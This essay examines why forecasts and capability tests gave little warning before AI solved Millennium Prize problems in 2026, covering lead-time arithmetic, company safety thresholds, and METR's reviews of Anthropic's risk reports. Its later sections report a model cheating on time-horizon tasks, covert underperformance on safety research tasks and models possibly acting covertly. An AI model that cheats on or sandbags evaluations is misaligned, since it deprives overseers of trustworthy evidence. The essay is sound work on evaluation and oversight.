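Panellists with low forecasts had seen the same scores but thought they measured a different skill. One mathematician noted that olympiad problems take students an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, whereas Millennium problems "can consume entire careers without a solution". Models also solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. A specialist accepted that AI could get new results with known methods, but thought these "would be very easy for top working mathematicians". Others argued that AI would need a new architecture, or that training a model to surpass experts was a different problem from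 training it to match them. Some based their forecasts on the historical rate of one Millennium problem solved in 25 years.

The argument about known techniques was better than it now looks. The Navier–Stokes proof, for instance, completed a strategy that people had invented. But forecasters were wrong to assume that known techniques, applied with enough skill and persistence, couldn't solve such an important problem.

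The historical rate was a weaker argument because it measured how fast people solved these problems without AI. Mayland also worried about judging difficulty by human standards, because a problem that is extremely hard for people might be relatively easy for a machine that can do enormous amounts of computation.

### Olympiad gold in the 2022 tournament

Forecasters had already expected a simpler achievement, gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to take AI longer than it did. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks and some nearer events. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*,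 from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the two groups were about equally accurate over the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, so the superforecasters' larger error on this question doesn't reflect worse forecasting overall.

By early July 2025, forecasts of olympiad gold had become much better. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected a publicly available language model to win gold in January 2026, according to a related estimate in *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize be won?* (2023). The winning models weren't public yet, so this estimate may have been even closer than it seems. Forecasters had apparently learned from the models released in the intervening years, but a forecast that becomes accurate only months before the event leaves little time to prepare.

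### Crowds on the Millennium problems

Several websites asked about the Millennium problems as well. On Metaculus, a small group estimated when an AI working independently would solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal (Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024)). isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, put a different question to the site's users, and 230 people had answered it by November 2025. Traders on a play-money market priced the chance of a solution by AI in *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*

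| Date of forecast | What AI would have to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Solve one independently and have the proof published | Median of December 2033, with 39% before 2030 |
| July 2025 | Solve one before 2030 | 31% |
| August–September 2025 | Solve or substantially help to solve one by 2030 (LEAP's experts) | 20% |
| November 2025 | Solve the next one to fall | 38% |
| June 2026 | Solve one independently and have the proof published | Median of December 2035, with 26.5% before 2030 |

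Between the first and last rows, the median Metaculus forecast shifted to a date two years later, even though in those seventeen months AI won olympiad gold, solved some of Erdős's minor problems and disproved the unit distance conjecture. Only 14 people had answered in January 2025 and 17 in June 2026, so a few new or neglected forecasts could explain the change. Even so, it gives some reason to doubt that crowds will update promptly when AI passes a precursor test.

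Some of the error was about who would find the solution. In Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters put the chance of a solution by anyone, human or machine, at 58%. Traders in a narrower market, *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, gave Google DeepMind's team a 22% chance in December 2025 and 13% by March 2026. They were right to doubt that team, but anyone who took the falling price as a sign that AI was making little progress would have been badly misled.

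### Forecasts that came close and forecasts that were too fast

In January 2026, the Planned Obsolescence blog's author made ten predictions for the year, each with a rough probability, and scored them that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). The author gave about an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad, and several systems got perfect scores in July. The author gave only about a 20% chance that AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. By August the author considered this forecast "beaten in spirit", because AI had found the mathematics for such a paper, though it perhaps could not explain it well enough to write the paper.

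The author hadn't underestimated AI on every task. The forecasts had also given AI about a 20% chance of being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, which it was still far from doing, and about an 80% chance for a child's birthday party, which it wasn't clear that AI could organise. Progress exceeded the forecasts most in mathematics. The author acknowledged choosing tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI.

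Some people expected discoveries too soon. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, but a different OpenAI model solved one a little over eight months after the deadline. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, which the same collection marks as mostly false.

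Forecasters also often expected AI to do AI research and other work sooner than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only one, Olympiad gold by 2025, came true. The four failures included AI writing 90% of code by the end of 2025 and AI agents joining the workforce that year. Claude did reach 90% of code at Anthropic, but this was nine months late and at a single AI company.

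Whether past forecasts look too slow or too fast depends on who made them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts over eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, whose own forecasts were too slow, suggests that readers would have done well to interpret a company leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months. This rule probably works only while progress stays fast, and the leaders, though nearly right, had a commercial reason to sound optimistic.

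### Why most forecasts were too late

#### The scores may not have been informative

The panel's forecasts can't settle whether test scores gave careful readers any warning of discovery. Panellists who relied on olympiad and FrontierMath scores came closer than those who dismissed them, but all their forecasts were about the same event, so the optimists may just have been lucky.

Events inside OpenAI are better evidence that scores were informative. 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题* (2026) reports that the model that solved Navier–Stokes began training on August 28, 2026, and soon got unprecedented benchmark scores. Within days, staff were trying it on the open Millennium problems. The high scores came before the major discovery, but a rumour about rivals prompted the attempt, so staff may not have taken the scores alone as a sign that the model was ready.

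#### Forecasters may have discounted the scores

According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert on the panel expected AI to reach 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but saw only a 20% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by then. The experts evidently expected models to do very well on research-level test questions well before they helped solve a famous open problem.

This view was defensible in September 2025, because AI had not yet solved even the minor Erdős problems and had no results in difficulty between school contests and famous conjectures. By June 2026 it was much harder to defend. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), an experienced forecaster, writes that a year earlier he hadn't thought language models were particularly good at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. He sensibly changed his mind, but only after they had solved important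 open problems.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, describes a less sensible reaction. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that AI solving Millennium problems was a reason to panic. He complains that some people now treat each such achievement as something everyone expected and name a harder one as the real sign, a habit that would stop any test, however good, from warning them.

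Panellists also underestimated how fast scores would rise. In spring 2026, LEAP asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR had measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Someone who misjudged progress this badly would have predicted discovery too late, even if they knew exactly what score would lead to it.

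#### The models and budgets may have been hidden

Outsiders could not have tested the model that solved Navier–Stokes. It had been in training for eight days when its agents found the answer, and OpenAI described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, and Sam Altman put the cost at around $10 million, according to 凤凰网. djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that internal models also helped resolve the Riemann hypothesis.

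Public tests missed such models partly by design. Harvard FAS reports that the organisers of First Proof turned down offers to test internal models in their second round because they wanted to assess systems any mathematician could use. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* points out that the most impressive results had come from inside AI companies, which disclosed little about how they got them. Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 Erdős problems is fully public, but by default it allows each system only $300 per problem.

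Secret models explain more of the surprise than large budgets do. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result in OpenAI's October release cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, which many outsiders could afford, but the results came from an unreleased model. Still, a public model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July, so anyone could have seen by then that AI was solving well-known problems.

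Secrecy also can't explain the panel's forecasts from September 2025, because the model that solved Navier–Stokes didn't exist yet, even inside OpenAI. Errors made a year ahead more likely came from discounting the scores and underestimating their growth. Secrecy matters more in the last few weeks, when only the developer could run a test of the new model that might have changed people's minds.

Outsiders got some late warnings. On September 3, Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, called a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes "increasingly realistic". OpenAI's agents were already working on the problem and found the answer two days later.

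## How much warning precursor tests could give

Tao's remark came too late for anyone to act on it, but AI had reached easier mathematical goals months earlier. The date AI reached each goal shows how much warning it could have given. AI solved the first minor Erdős problems in early 2026 (treated as January in the table).

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step | Months before Navier–Stokes |
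|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | July 2025 | – | 14 |
| Minor Erdős problems | January 2026 | 6 | 8 |
| Unit distance conjecture | May 2026 | 4 | 4 |
| Navier–Stokes problem | September 2026 | 4 | 0 |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 2 | – |

AI took about four years to go from struggling with school word problems to winning Olympiad gold. The gaps between later milestones shrank from six months to two.

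The trend is less reliable than it looks, because the gaps depend on which steps someone picks in hindsight. Adding the Jacobian counterexample from July, for instance, would split the four-month gap before Navier–Stokes into two gaps of two months. The steps also differ in size.

However, lead times also shrink as progress speeds up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which would cut an eight-month lead to four months. Lead times measured on past models are therefore likely to be too long for the next ones.

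All of these lead times are for solving open problems that people had already posed. Nobody can calculate the lead time for open-ended discovery until an AI system has clearly made such a discovery.

### From lead time to usable warning

People get less warning than the lead time suggests, because they may not test a model as soon as it could pass, and because a response takes time. In the worst case,

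$$W = L - I - T - R$$

where $W$ is the usable warning, $L$ is the lead time, $I$ is the interval between tests, $T$ is the time a test takes and $R$ is the time the response needs. If $W$ is negative, the discovery arrives before the response is ready.

The figures in this table are invented and are in months. In the first row, a precursor test has a real lead of eight months, but developers run it every three months, each run takes half a month, and the safeguards take six months to build.

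| Situation | Lead | Interval | Test | Response | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 8 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | −1.5 |
| Monthly tests | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Half of the response prepared in advance | 8 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Progress twice as fast | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | −5.5 |
| Progress twice as fast, with both improvements | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |

With the original plan, the safeguards could be six weeks late even if the precursor test works perfectly, because the model might become able to pass just after a round of tests. On average, it would become able to pass halfway between rounds, and the safeguards would be ready on the day of the discovery. Preparing part of the response in advance helps more than testing more often, but if progress doubles in speed, doing both is still not quite enough.

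Real delays are similar in length. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush, according to its list of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR's eleven-week study of acceleration at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny.

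The model that solved Navier–Stokes found the answer eight days into its training, so a half-month test started at the beginning of training would not have finished in time to give any warning.

### Early proposals for tripwires and safety margins

Two proposals from 2024 tried to build time for a response into the tests. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) starts from commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". Developers would delay a model if the safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire and suggests six, including the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

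Most tests at the time were much easier than the tripwire capabilities. That was fine while models failed them, because a model that fails an easy test is probably far from dangerous. But passing an easy test doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that people could in principle run within a year or so. Developers can then design tests that are easier to run, covering skills a model would need to pass the limit eval. Failing one of these easier tests would be evidence that a model lacks the tripwire capability, but passing wouldn't show that the model has it.

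This works only if the cheaper skill really is necessary, which was doubtful for replication in 2026.

The other proposal is a protocol from METR for testing whether a model could cause serious harm by acting autonomously. METR designed it so that a small team could run it in around a month with a few million dollars. The result is a continuous score instead of a pass or fail, so that developers can see how far a model is from a threshold and how fast it is getting closer. Tasks at level $k$ take a person between $4^k$ and $4^{k+1}$ minutes. If $S$ is the sum of the agent's success rates at each level, its score in hours is

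$$H = \frac{4^S}{60}$$

In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the first five levels and fails all longer ones. These success rates sum to 3.34, which gives a score of 1.7 hours.

Developers would then raise the score to allow for better elicitation and any planned increase in scale, and compare the adjusted score with the threshold. METR thought a score below one hour made a substantial risk of catastrophe unlikely, even if the developer later scaled the model up fourfold. OpenAI's o3 scored well over an hour in 2025 by METR's later, somewhat different method. So this warning would have come more than a year before the major mathematical results of 2026, but it would have given little idea of when to expect them.

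METR intended the alarm to go off early and often be false. It suggested that developers respond by pausing and building better tests, rather than immediately adopting expensive safeguards that might turn out to be unnecessary. Developers then spend less on false alarms, but building the better tests uses up some of the lead time.

### Thresholds in company safety policies

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has a threshold for automated AI research that the company can reach in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, if automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The normal rate is the faster of the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help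 from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

Doubling the rate of progress fits two years of progress into one, which squares the yearly gain. In the policy's example, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, for a ninefold effective increase. At twice the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold increase.

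The policy sets no alert level below this threshold, though it says earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. Anthropic's earlier policy had a lower level from March 2025, when the company split its threshold in two. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its models had reached the lower level, and doing so required more subjective judgment than the company liked. Two weeks after saying so, it introduced the current type of policy. Semafor reports that the change also replaced a binary trigger for pausing development with more flexible responses.

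An earlier version also had a safety margin, a "6x scaling buffer". Such a buffer is useful only if developers can tell how a model would score after further scaling. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that its methods couldn't confidently predict this margin and that it had relied on rough predictions instead.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report's cutoff date can be up to 30 days before publication, so an ability that appears just after the cutoff could go unreported for seven months. The policy also requires a separate analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but someone has to notice those risks first.

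OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the lower level, "High", if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. The upper level, "Critical", is full automation. One sign of it is an AI research scientist better than any person, and another is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second sign can't give early warning, because it appears only after several months of very fast progress.

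The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the formula above. It sets "critical capability levels", including one for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. Each level has a lower alert threshold, intended to warn the company if a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. That requires a lead at least as long as the interval between tests, plus another six months if the response takes that long.

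### Anthropic's threshold in late 2026

Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of AI research, not discovery in general, but it is the best public example of a warning in use. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces most of its history through the company's filings to investors.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 15 | Last date covered by Anthropic's August Risk Report |
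| August 14 | Anthropic published the report, which put the acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | It warned investors that it might not identify an acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold |
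| November 10 | Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models |
| November 30 | It announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models |

The public therefore had eight days' notice. If Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, its announcement was almost four months late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) raised that possibility, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, read the published findings and concluded in November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

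These disagreements are about very small differences. METR calculated that the private version of the August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just below the threshold of 2. METR's estimate was far too uncertain to show whether Anthropic was above or below that threshold.

A change in the speed of progress also takes time to show up in test scores. Suppose a company's models normally gain 12 points a year on some index and then start to gain 24, which is one extra point a month. If each model's score could be off by three points, the extra progress takes three months just to match the error in a single score. By then, the research behind the faster progress is already finished.

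Anthropic avoided this delay by letting expectations count as evidence. But outsiders can't check the result, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, and it redacted its forecasts, among other material, from METR's assessment. A company with a commercial interest in the answer can also skew expectations more easily than measurements, in either direction.

The response came 20 days after the announcement. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wanted time for its safety and security measures to keep up with development. A company can pause releases in a day, but improving those measures will take longer.

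### What shortens or destroys a warning

Saturation is the most common problem. Once models pass nearly every task in a test, their scores no longer show how much they have improved. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had also saturated. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence.

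An easy test is informative while AI is far from the target, but it can saturate and become useless as AI gets close, when people most need it. METR's time-horizon tasks had this problem above 16 hours. Harder tasks would help, but developers have to build and check them while models keep improving.

Cheating makes scores ambiguous. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated. If the threshold for a warning were 40 hours, only the higher figure would trigger it. Reading the agent's full records can help settle individual cases, but this slows the test.

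Weak elicitation shortens the warning a test gives. If evaluators get so little out of a model that it looks three months less advanced than it is, the model will pass three months late, leaving three months less warning. Some of Anthropic's 2024 tests didn't let models reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best, though the company thought this made little difference. Under METR's protocol, evaluators consider whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the score. METR also suggests giving the model a computing budget of at least twice what a person would cost for the same task. The agent software also affects scores, as Claude Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench Hard showed.

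Companies can also use a model internally for months before anyone outside can test it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an unreleased system called Model 2, and company policy requires these reports to include any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. This requirement leaves out internal models that the company considers no riskier than those it has already analysed. In mathematics, the largest jumps came from internal models, so tests run only after public release can come after the discovery.

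Finally, a model may deliberately do worse than it can, as OpenAI found in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

### How much rests on capability tests

These problems matter more if test results are the main reason for thinking that a model is safe. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI acting on goals its developers didn't intend) was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a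 higher risk.

The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions.

Some invented figures show how much this kind of argument depends on capability. Suppose that catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing it, to try, and to get past the safeguards:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capable}) \times P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail})$$

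Multiplying probabilities of 2%, 10% and 50% gives a risk of 0.1%. If the next model is 80% likely to be capable, instead of 2%, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 4%, or 40 times as high. The safeguards are exactly as good as before, but they had only halved the original risk.

When a developer argues that a model is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, a missed warning removes most of that argument at once, and the developer may not know it. Anthropic's report lists related limitations, including that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes. The argument will also eventually stop working, because developers are trying to make models more capable.

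METR's reviews of automated research risk raise a similar concern. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger, so the time to respond may have started in July.

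### Testing for the target itself

After back-testing scheming precursors, Apollo Research recommended testing the capability of interest directly wherever possible. Direct tests avoid the hardest question about any precursor, which is whether it appears before the capability. Their results are also harder to dismiss, since nobody can say that the test measured a different skill.

A direct test gives no lead time, because a model that passes it already has the ability. This common objection is serious for governments, which may need months to prepare and can't stop other developers from building similar models in the meantime. It is weaker for a company that tests a new model before using it widely, because the company can hold the model back until its safeguards are ready. But the company has to run the test before staff start giving the model important problems, and OpenAI's staff started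 doing that within days of the start of training.

A direct test can also give some advance warning if it detects rare successes. Suppose an agent now makes a discovery in 1% of attempts and its odds of success double every month. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become even after about 6.6 doublings, so evaluators who detected the 1% rate now would have more than six months' warning before the agent succeeded half the time. But detecting such a low rate takes many attempts. With 30 attempts, evaluators would have only about a 26% chance of seeing at least one success, and in a field without a quick verifier, experts would have to judge every attempt.

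This warning is also about reliable discovery, and the first discoveries can come earlier. OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6% of the problems it attempted for the October release, but that was more than 200 results. A low success rate may already be enough to matter for a company that can afford thousands of attempts.

Direct tests therefore seem better for deciding whether to take costly action, and precursor tests better for deciding when to run direct tests. A developer could run a cheap precursor test every month and run the more expensive direct test when a model passes. A false alarm would then cost only the price of a direct test. A miss would still be dangerous, so the developer should also run direct tests on a fixed schedule, regardless of the precursor results.

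### What a useful set of tests would contain

The hardest test in the set should be as close as possible to open-ended discovery. Evaluators could give an agent a field, some data and a computing budget, but no question, method or score. Specialists would then compare its findings with those of human teams without knowing which were which, and other researchers would repeat the most important experiments. METR has started to use more open-ended tasks, including one called Sunlight, in which an agent does research and writes a report. Its assessment of AI agents in early 2026 used eight open-ended challenges, from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight, but people still set the goal in all of them (METR, 2026).

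Evaluators could make easier versions of the same task by supplying the question, then the method, then a score. An agent that succeeds only with all three is probably further from independent discovery than one that needs just the question. Jaffe and Sherburn's experiment-design tasks already include versions with and without a visible score. Adding help in steps would also make zero scores, like those on Apollo Research's hardest tests, less common.

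Skills that models haven't yet mastered deserve the most attention. Agents can already recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, including some that would take people weeks, so a test of sustained programming would give little further warning. But agents are still bad at judging whether their own experiments support a claim, as *PaperBenchX* showed. Scores on that skill could still rise a long way, and a rise would be more informative than another gain in coding.

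Each test should also have a human baseline, and developers can drop any test that predicts later results no better than general ability does.

How developers run the tests matters as much as what the tests contain. They should test the strongest internal model before staff use it widely, with elicitation at least as good as what the company's own researchers use. When results are unclear, METR's protocol has a useful rule: repeat the test until the whole margin of error is below the threshold, or else treat the model as having passed. Outsiders should be able to check the results. Companies have allowed this at least once, when METR assessed the risks from agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

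When developers fix the thresholds and periods in advance, they should also write down how they will respond. Crossing a low threshold should lead to easy steps, such as more testing, and crossing a higher one should lead to more disruptive ones, such as delaying a model. Apollo Research suggests that developers tell government AI safety institutes about a precursor ability as soon as they identify it, and that the institutes then alert each other. That would give governments some of the lead time that only companies have now.

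Developers should then publish every miss and false alarm, including those from tests they have since dropped. After a few generations of models, people could estimate lead times for research skills from real warnings instead of reconstructing them from a list of famous results.
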